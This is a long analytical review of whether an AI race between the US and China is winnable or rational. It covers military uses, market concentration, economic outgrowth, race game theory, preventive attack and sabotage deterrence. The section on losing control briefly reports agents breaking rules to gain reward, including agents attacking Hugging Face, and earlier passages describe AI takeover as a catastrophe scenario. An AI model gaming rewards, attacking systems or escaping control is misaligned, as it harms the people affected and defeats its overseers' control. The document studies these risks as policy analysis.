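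Superhuman hackers could do more damage than this and attack more places at once. But Fearon expects damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister with orders in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" that could help launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

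A more plausible danger is a sudden advantage in a conventional war. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", a new capability that suddenly proved decisive. His example was a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the enemy unable to hack back. He described a strike that could upset the military balance in an important region, though it would not touch the enemy's missiles. Fearon agrees that a country able to protect its own systems while blinding its enemy's could gain a lot, at least in the short run.

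The advantage would be smaller if both sides had similar AI, because defenders could use theirs to find and repair flaws. The attacker also can't be sure that nobody has hacked its own systems, which makes complicated operations riskier.

### How long new weapons take to arrive

Mitre, a RAND researcher, distinguishes wonder weapons from "systemic shifts", such as a change in whether forces are easier to hide or to find. He says military history suggests that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it first.

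*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses the history of electricity to argue that a general-purpose technology takes decades to transform a military. Electricity was such a technology because it kept improving, had uses almost everywhere and depended on other inventions to be useful. Practical dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity transformed American factories only in the 1920s, after their owners had rearranged them around electric motors.

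Armed forces were just as slow. The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half its battle fleet could aim and fire its guns from a central position. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet adopted radio in 1900, and radar became important only in the Second World War. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio, partly because captains disliked receiving orders at sea. Submarines, which had fewer uses and needed fewer other changes, spread faster. The first modern submarine entered American service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet.

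Domestic industry mattered too. Russia used electronic jamming in combat as early as 1904, but its electrical industry was weak and depended on foreign parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its army had few telephones and sent some orders by radio without proper encryption. The Germans listened in and captured about 100,000 men. Russia's submarines, by contrast, were nearly as good as Britain's. If AI resembles electricity, a country will need many ordinary engineers and companies that know how to use it, as well as a few brilliant laboratories. China's policy of spreading AI through its economy would prepare it well for that kind of contest.

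Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They allow that new technologies may now spread faster. AI could also do some of the work that slowed electricity's adoption, such as redesigning factories and writing training manuals. Their argument is also of little use for predicting the spread of a single new weapon, which could be as fast as the submarine's or faster.

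Past weapons programmes give some idea of the delays. The United States chose the design of its F-35 fighter in 2001, first flew the aircraft in 2006 and had its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. Even if AI had instantly completed all the work before the first flight, the rest would still have taken almost nine years. Countries can move much faster when they are frightened. The Manhattan Project took about three years to build the atomic bomb, and the American navy sent a submarine on patrol with Polaris missiles four years after starting the missile programme. Ukraine, which had made few military drones before 2022, was making more than a million a year by 2024.

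AI would probably save the most time in design, software, simulation and paperwork. It could speed up physical tests less, because a sensor meant to find submarines has to be tested in different seas and seasons. Robots could speed up production, but only after somebody builds them and supplies their materials. Fearon thinks making good use of AI in the arms industry also requires settling disputes about money and power, which depends more on a country's institutions than on its technology. An army must then practise with a new weapon and learn how far to trust it.

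A rough guess from these cases is that a leader could use new hacking tools within days or weeks and mass-produce new kinds of small drones within a year or two. A network that tracked every enemy submarine, or a shield against hundreds of missiles, would probably take at least three or four years, unless robot factories were already working on a large scale. The rival would see many of the satellites and interceptors going up and could start hiding its weapons better. A leader seven months ahead would have the hacking tools and perhaps the first drones before its rival had equally good AI.

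## Whether the AI economy has room for only one winner

Even if better AI could not disarm a nuclear power, it might make one country rich enough to dominate the rest. A single company might capture the world market for AI, or one country's economy might outgrow all the others.

In a winner-take-all market, a small advantage brings nearly all the sales. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Piped water is the usual example, because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay its own pipes. Social networks can also be winner-take-all, even though a second network is cheap to build, because people join the one their friends already use.

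### What could produce a single winner

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines which of these forces apply to companies like OpenAI. The clearest is the cost of training. A developer pays once to train a model, however many people use it, and then pays relatively little to answer each question. The same model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a company that has paid for it can enter many industries at once.

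Spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled each year for 15 years, so a market of any given size could support fewer developers each year. But the market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether it or the spending would grow faster. The table below uses invented numbers. The cost of a leading model starts at $10 billion and triples each year, while customers pay developers $60 billion more than it costs to run the models.

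| Year | Cost of a leading model | Developers supported if the market doubles yearly | Developers supported if the market triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | $30 billion | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | $90 billion | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | $270 billion | 1 | 6 |

User data might also help the leader. A popular chatbot collects more conversations, which its developer can use to improve the next model and attract more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this "data flywheel" and varies its strength to find where a market with several competitors tips into monopoly. The simulation cannot show whether the real market has passed that point. Korinek and Vipra note that conversations with users are not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that extra data can help a lagging company more than the leader if the value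 of additional data falls quickly enough as a company collects more.

Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join, are weak in AI. Someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up. That could change if other companies built their products on top of one chatbot, as they did with the iPhone. OpenAI tried to encourage this in November 2023 by letting outsiders make custom versions of ChatGPT, and outsiders made more than 100,000 of them within a year.

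Some customers can switch models more easily than others. A software company can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code. On Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025, according to data Graylin cites. People who chat with an assistant at home are slower to switch, especially if it remembers their earlier conversations. Korinek and Vipra think this inertia makes a dominant company much harder to displace.

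Finally, the leader can spend its revenue on more compute, build a better model and earn still more. How much it gains depends on how much the extra spending improves the model. In Amodei's illustration from January 2025, ten times the spending raised the share of coding tasks a model could solve by 20 percentage points. On the same curve, a company that spends twice as much as its competitor gets only about six points more. Its lead would compound only if customers paid a great deal for those six points. A company with less revenue can also raise money from investors or a parent business. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three on the user-voting leaderboard now called Arena.

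Korinek and Vipra add one force that older technology markets lacked, a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. If this loop became strong enough, it could outweigh all the other forces in the list, but the evidence described earlier does not show that it has become that strong.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led its Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led the index between then and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

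Companies have kept the lead for longer than the seven-week figure suggests, because that figure counts models and OpenAI sometimes overtook its own. Its o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then its o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months straight. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI also held first place from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

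But being first gave little advantage when the second-best model was almost as good. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the uncertainty in each score was several points. Some of the 17 changes of leader involved equally small margins.

Prices also suggest strong competition. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months after releasing GPT-4. They thought the leading developers were close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Some of the fall came from greater efficiency, which would have let even a monopolist charge less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes falling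 prices to both competition and efficiency.

Open-weight models limit what the leader can charge, because a company can charge a high price for an ability only until others give it away. By Graylin's figures, Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 scored within a few percent of the best American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, so it attracts the customers who care most about price. Customers can also build on open models, as Cursor did when it based its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Epoch, the best open models that run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less.

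These low prices don't rule out a monopoly later. Korinek and Vipra point out that companies in many online platform markets lost money at first, until most gave up and the survivors raised prices. If AI developers charge only enough to cover the cost of running their models, they can't recover what they spent on training, and investors won't fund those losses forever.

Revenue has been more concentrated than technical ability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's models, had another 30%. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, later estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from about half in 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic had 40% and Google 21%. OpenAI had lost its lead within two years, but three American companies together still had almost 90% of the market.

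*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a large market share doesn't prove a company can raise prices, because customers may prefer its product and be free to leave. The paper argues that the structure of the supply chain determines where companies can hold market power. In the AI supply chain, chips have the fewest suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. So far, AI developers have competed fiercely with one another while nearly all of them bought chips from Nvidia.

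Arbel and Tokson conclude from this kind of evidence that an American lead in AI resembles a lead in any other competitive industry, though they acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether a developer could eventually protect its position. The record since 2024 supports their conclusion for the current market, in which several companies can build nearly the same thing. It is much weaker evidence about a market in which only one company has superintelligence.

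### Many leaders from one country

The leading company on Epoch AI's index has changed often, but it has always been American.

American developers can all buy Nvidia's best chips, borrow from the same investors and hire one another's staff. When Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, it uses resources that OpenAI could also have bought. A Chinese company with equally good researchers can't buy the same chips because of export controls. The lead in web search similarly passed between companies from the same part of California in the early 2000s, when Google overtook AltaVista and Yahoo.

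Turnover among companies is poor evidence that the American lead is about to disappear. That lead is also poor evidence that the market is winner-take-all, and it brings less economic power than a monopoly would. If several American companies offer a German carmaker almost the same AI, they have to compete on price, and the carmaker keeps much of the benefit. The US government could get more leverage by telling all of them to stop selling to a country, but that country might then turn to Chinese models.

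Even a real natural monopoly might not give one company the whole world, because governments can keep a second producer in business. Large airliners are so expensive to develop that the world has had room for only two big makers, and European governments supported one of them, Airbus, with loans for decades. China keeps out Google's search engine, which handles most of the world's searches, and Baidu became the leading search engine there. China also keeps out ChatGPT. Strong winner-take-all forces are therefore more likely to produce one winner in each bloc than one winner overall.

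### Which country uses AI best

Jeffrey Ding, whose work on electricity and armed forces the previous section described, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power mainly through diffusion, their spread into use across the economy. He thinks people who study who invents a technology often focus on the wrong stage. The country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to thousands of different workplaces. Higher productivity makes it richer than its rivals, and it can turn some of that wealth into military power.

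One of Ding's cases is the contest between the United States and Japan over computers. By the late 1980s Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors and led in consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. But American businesses used computers more widely, which Ding attributes to American universities training far more people in software and computer science. American productivity growth sped up sharply in the second half of the 1990s, while Japan's economy stagnated.

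Japan's lead in chips did not bring lasting economic dominance. It is less clear how much of the reversal was due to computers, because Japan's property and stock markets also collapsed in the early 1990s and its banks took years to recover.

People often use Ding's theory to predict that China will win, because its government emphasizes adoption so heavily (the AI Plus policy described earlier). Ding is more doubtful. He has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that observers overestimate its power by counting patents and leading companies.

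The adoption figures are inconclusive. In a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 said in August 2025 that they used generative AI. China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users that June, or about 37% of the population. China had more users but a lower rate of use, though the surveys covered different age groups and asked different questions. According to Graylin's more recent figures for China, ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has passed 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times.

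None of these numbers measures productivity, which is what matters in Ding's theory. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, and one company testing a model may download it many times. A better comparison would measure how much more each country's factories, hospitals and offices produce because of AI, but nobody has a reliable estimate yet. China's large share of new industrial robots is some evidence that it could do well in manufacturing.

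Armed forces have the same problem. Graylin says the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and cites reports that the military planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If so, a delay in using AI can cancel a seven-month lead in building it. China's military may have delays of its own, but outsiders know less about them.

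Ding's theory applies least well to superintelligence. Diffusion takes decades partly because people have to learn new skills and reorganise their work. An AI that could do the work of an engineer would supply the skills that were scarce in his historical cases, so the country with the best AI might also be the fastest to spread it. Managers, regulators and customers would still have to allow its use.

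### Two unequal AI powers

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, thinks the most likely outcome is that neither country wins. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), he forecast "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". Each country would lead in some parts of AI, and a lead in one part would not automatically bring a lead in the others.

He thought the United States had a clear lead in the most capable models and a larger one in compute, with American companies controlling about 70% of it and Chinese companies about 10%. He saw China's opportunity in selling slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and in building AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. He considered the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for drafting text, routine programming and customer service. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race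 is More Complicated Than You Think*, had similarly divided the contest into at least five races, including those to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape which technology other countries use.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits Kahl's forecast. American companies stayed ahead at the frontier, and Chinese open-weight models spread widely, even in the United States. But one of his reasons has weakened. He thought a divided outcome had become more likely because Trump had just agreed to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips. China has bought few of them, and Washington has since tightened its controls.

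Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, also doubts that either country will pull far ahead, because Chinese companies are only a few months behind American ones. He worries instead that developing countries will choose cheap Chinese models that serve authoritarian governments well, even if American models are somewhat better. That would give China influence without a technical lead.

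Both forecasts assume that a country ahead in models can't quickly use them to catch up in robots and factories. This assumption is reasonable for present AI. It would be much less reasonable if AI could design the robots, run the factories and plan the next round of investment. The country with better models might then end up ahead in everything.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage peacefully, just by growing faster than everyone else. He calls the piece speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively, but it is the strongest case for economic domination because it doesn't depend on war or on one company having a monopoly.

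Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI makes one grow by 30% a year while the other continues at 3%.

| Years | Faster economy | Slower economy | Faster economy's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 169 | 106 | 61% |
| 5 | 371 | 116 | 76% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 134 | 91% |

After ten years the faster economy is about ten times as large as the slower one. If it started with a quarter of world output, roughly America's present share, and everyone else grew by 3% a year, it would end up with 77%. No large economy has grown this fast. China's grew by about 10% a year for three decades, and by 14% in its best recent year. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

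The example also assumes that the slower country never gets the technology behind the boom. If its own boom began seven months later, the leader would be only about 15% larger, and that ratio would stay the same as long as both grew by 30%.

Davidson's answer is that growth itself might keep speeding up. In today's economy, higher output doesn't quickly produce more workers. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which raises output again. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

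Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's initial output, t is time, and k determines how strongly size raises growth. If an economy is twice as large as its rival and starts out growing at 10% a year, the rival starts at 5%. The larger economy is three times the rival's size after five years and eleven times after nine. Its output becomes infinite in the formula at ten years, so something must slow its growth before then. But the ratio between the two economies, which would stay constant under ordinary growth, keeps widening here even though both countries have the same technology.

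Trade changes this result because countries that trade freely share many of the inputs to growth, so the size that matters is the whole trading bloc's. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from everyone else.

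Davidson thinks the United States might pass the threshold of half of world output through its lead in AI. He says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A share of 25% can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would go from a third of theirs to eight-thirds, or 73% of the total. The eightfold figure looks too high for the Industrial Revolution alone. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870. A similar rise would only just bring the United States to the threshold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so Davidson considers a bloc of them more likely to outgrow the rest than the United States alone.

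No country makes everything it needs, so leaving the world economy would be expensive. The United States, for example, would have to reinvent the chip-printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would keep its share if every country's output fell by the same proportion, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover from the loss in less than two years. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms of trade.

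Raw materials and energy could slow the boom long before this. In the example above, the faster economy becomes almost 14 times as large in ten years. If American electricity and copper use grew as fast, the country would need about twice as much electricity as the world generates today and roughly as much copper as all the world's mines now produce. An economy that grew mainly through software would need much less of both, but one that grew by building robots and factories would still need a lot. Other countries control some of the essential materials. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and when it restricted exports in 2025, a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a factory in Chicago for a week.

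Davidson himself finds imitation the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technologies, while everyone else can copy them, which is how Japan and later China grew so quickly. To stop this, the American government would have to prevent its companies from selling their most valuable products abroad. The companies would resist, because foreigners own most of what AI needs to be useful. In Davidson's example, an American AI tells German workers how to build robots with the machines already in their factory, and those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. He expects that even with a large American lead in AI, most manufacturing would take place in other countries.

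A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that secrets would leak much less once AI did the research, because no human would know them and human spies could not infiltrate a company made up of AIs. With a head start of years, or perhaps only months, even a small country might then outgrow the world, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good point about discoveries that stay inside a data centre, but it applies much less to products, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart, and a country that refuses to sell robots gives up much of the income that was supposed to make it rich.

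Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. The United States is not currently organised for such an effort. He thinks it is most likely to come from a group of allies trying to leave authoritarian countries behind, for example by extending today's export controls, or from a small group that has seized power in a coup.

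Davidson also considers whether a single company could do it. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of robots and factories, while the rest of the world had physical capital worth $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled once a year, which is his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would be worth only about $1.7 trillion by then. He considers the company's success unlikely but plausible, particularly if AI has gone far beyond AGI by the time the company starts building.

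Even an enormous economic lead might be temporary. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space before the others did. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have an advantage nobody could copy. But a country with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of these resources, unless the first country to arrive could keep the others out.

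The other countries would see this coming and would have several years to decide whether to let it happen. They might accept being poorer than the leader, but they would have strong reasons to stop it from becoming so powerful that they could never resist it again, and some of them would still have nuclear weapons. Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that they would use force, so his argument is about what an economy could do if its rivals let it.

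## Whether racing is rational if the lead would be decisive

Even if China is racing and the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the other, it doesn't follow that the United States should go faster. Winning is worth little to a country that loses control of its AI, and a country can't win if its rival attacks before it finishes. Racing could make loss of control and an attack more likely, but premise 5 assumes that neither will happen.

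### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

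A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so skimping on safety has more effect on who wins.

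In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but the wins it would have had anyway become riskier. With n teams, these two effects balance when each team chooses the safety level

s = µ / (en)

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a precaution level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would be better off agreeing to take full precautions, because each would still win half the time and the winner's AI would always work. But each would gain by cheating unless they could hold each other to the agreement.

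If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by e. At e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 takes 30% of full precautions. If it took more, the second team could overtake it by taking none. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the formulas in the paper.

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
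|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and so does a wider range of capability. Adding teams usually increases it, which matters for the US-China race because each country has several companies competing with one another as well as with the other country's. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. They were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an extra reason to take risks.

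These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of e and µ. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed both assumptions for a race between two states. In their version luck matters too, and the first state's chance of winning is

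exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are each state's capability minus its safety level, and m is decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead wins the race. Bostrom's sense of the word instead concerns what the winner can do afterwards. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% if m is 10.

They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a precaution raises a state's chance of winning by more. They also found that in most races, states are safer if they know both sides' capabilities than if each knows only its own. Two states that discover their capabilities are far apart compete less, while two that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive.

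The Manhattan Project is an example of how ignorance of a rival's progress can make a race worse. Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to support nuclear research, but said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. An American government that overestimates China's progress could make the same mistake with AI.

The race also becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more. A state that takes precautions falls behind, but everyone shares the benefit, so each state takes too few. AI probably fits this version better than the original model, since a company in second place could also lose control of a dangerous system.

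### Four sets of payoffs

People who favour racing often see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with such payoffs and change them in three steps.

| Version | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Left behind | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races |
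|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Racing is riskier | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race | Race |
| The prize is less certain | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Either | Race |
| Cooperation brings benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Hold back | Race |

They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. An AI might pursue its own goals and take over, or a small group might use an obedient AI to seize power. A rival might start a war to stop the project. Societies might break down under too many rapid changes, or gradually hand control to AI because everyone who refused would fall behind. Technical research into making AI obey its developers would directly address only the risk of an AI taking over. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, agreements and changes in institutions, which take time.

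This change makes the outcome worse, but if racing was the better choice for each side before, it still is. Two governments can therefore understand that a race is extremely dangerous and still race.

The second change lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Its rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centres, or the lead could be too small (the gap reading). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race.

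Only the third change makes each country better off holding back if it expects the other to do the same. It raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because the two countries could work together on safety research, on preventing misuse and on ways to check each other's compliance. Game theorists call the resulting situation a trust dilemma or stag hunt. The argument therefore depends on how much the countries would gain from cooperating, and the paper does not estimate how likely they are to cooperate successfully.

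In all four versions, racing remains the best reply to a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race in that case, partly because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If mutual racing were worth −1, a country would do better to let its rival win than to join in. The choice would also depend on how much a second racer added to the danger, since holding back would not save anyone if the rival were going to build an uncontrollable AI anyway.

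They think it is unrealistic to assume that a rival will race whatever happens, because each country watches what the other does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China races if the United States holds back, and an 80% chance if the United States races. With the racers' own payoffs, America's average is 2.4 whether it races or holds back. With the second set of payoffs, its average from racing is only 1.6. These averages are only an illustration, because the payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes. But they show that racing can be a mistake even in a prisoner's dilemma if it makes the rival more likely to race.

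### The rival's reason to attack first

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' main assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, a race would be dangerous for the same reasons it looks necessary.

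If an American superintelligence could make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have to stop it before it was finished. China might hack American data centres or strike them with conventional missiles, hoping that Washington would not start a nuclear war in response. It would accept more risk the more it expected to lose.

Secrecy wouldn't solve this problem. China could keep up by stealing American research, which would deny the United States a decisive lead, and if it couldn't steal the research, it would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide how close it was to superintelligence, but a project that large would be hard to keep secret. Or China might expect to win,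 but the race would then have to be so close that neither side could risk pausing for safety.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a two-year lead and spend part of it on safety. A long lead would give the United States time to be careful, but China would also realize it was going to lose. The deal he would then offer China would work only if China believed that a country about to become all-powerful would keep its word.

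Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind in AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence that a preventive attack is likely, because players in a game don't risk their own cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives reasons to doubt that leaders would launch one. They have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. They might also be unable to destroy a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine them fighting a nuclear power over computers that look harmless.

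History mostly supports these doubts. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China had no bomb yet. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI had begun an intelligence explosion.

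They list three risks of racing: it might lead to war, the United States might lose the race, and humans might lose control of AI altogether. They also describe how war could start without a deliberate plan to stop a rival's AI. Governments can count missiles and planes, but they can't count AI capability in the same way, so two governments could both believe that they were stronger and would win a war. Taiwan makes this more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory.

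The paper is not independent support for *Against racing to AGI*, because it shares two of its authors.

### Winning and then losing control

A country holds a decisive advantage only as long as it controls the AI behind that advantage. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the racers' assumptions make it worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

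Loss of control would be more likely with an AI that gave a decisive lead because it would have to be far ahead of every other country's AI and armed forces. With rivals only months behind, that would take extremely rapid progress. Methods that controlled one model might fail on a much more capable one a few weeks later, and researchers would have little time to find out. This part of the argument is stronger if a decisive lead requires a large gap than if the leader needs to be only slightly ahead when it reaches a critical level.

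Defenders of racing can reply that progress also helps safety research. Researchers learn more from studying powerful models than weak ones, and powerful models may eventually do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Racing also makes warnings less useful. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

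Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get the rewards they were trained to seek. Part of their evidence is reports on OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents were far from superintelligent and OpenAI stopped them, so the incident doesn't show that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But it is now harder to assume that developers in a hurry will solve the problem of control along the way.

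If the AI obeyed its controllers and gave the United States power over China, it would also give those controllers power over Congress, the courts and the voters. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a coup much more likely, whether by a company's managers or by a few officials. A race would increase the danger, because the project would have to be fast and secret, with little public oversight. This weakens the judgement that American domination would be better than Chinese domination, because the United States might not remain a democracy.

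### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Wang had paid for the "AI War" advertisement just weeks earlier. The three accept that a rival would have strong reasons to stop a superintelligence project, but they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. No major power would bid for dominance if it knew that others would sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

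A country would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that these threats would cost less than an all-out race and would be less likely to fail.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has drawn most of the criticism. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country can be almost certain that launching a nuclear attack will bring a devastating reply, but it can be much less sure that sabotage will stop it from building AI, so it may take the chance. Sabotage also has to prevent the AI from being built, and it may only cause a delay if the target can repair the damage or move its work elsewhere.

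In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS argue that a country would struggle to know when to act against a rival's AI project. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but nobody knows exactly which training run would lead to superintelligence. A government might attack a project that was no threat, or wait until it was too late. If an intelligence explosion took only weeks, it could be over before a rival had understood what was happening and agreed on a response.

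Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that bombing cannot destroy an algorithm. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need less equipment to reach a given level of capability, so attacks on large data centres would slow progress only temporarily. Companies would meanwhile improve their defences. If sabotage and hacking stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then have to decide whether to fire at a nuclear power because it suspected, perhaps wrongly, that a particular building contained a dangerous AI.

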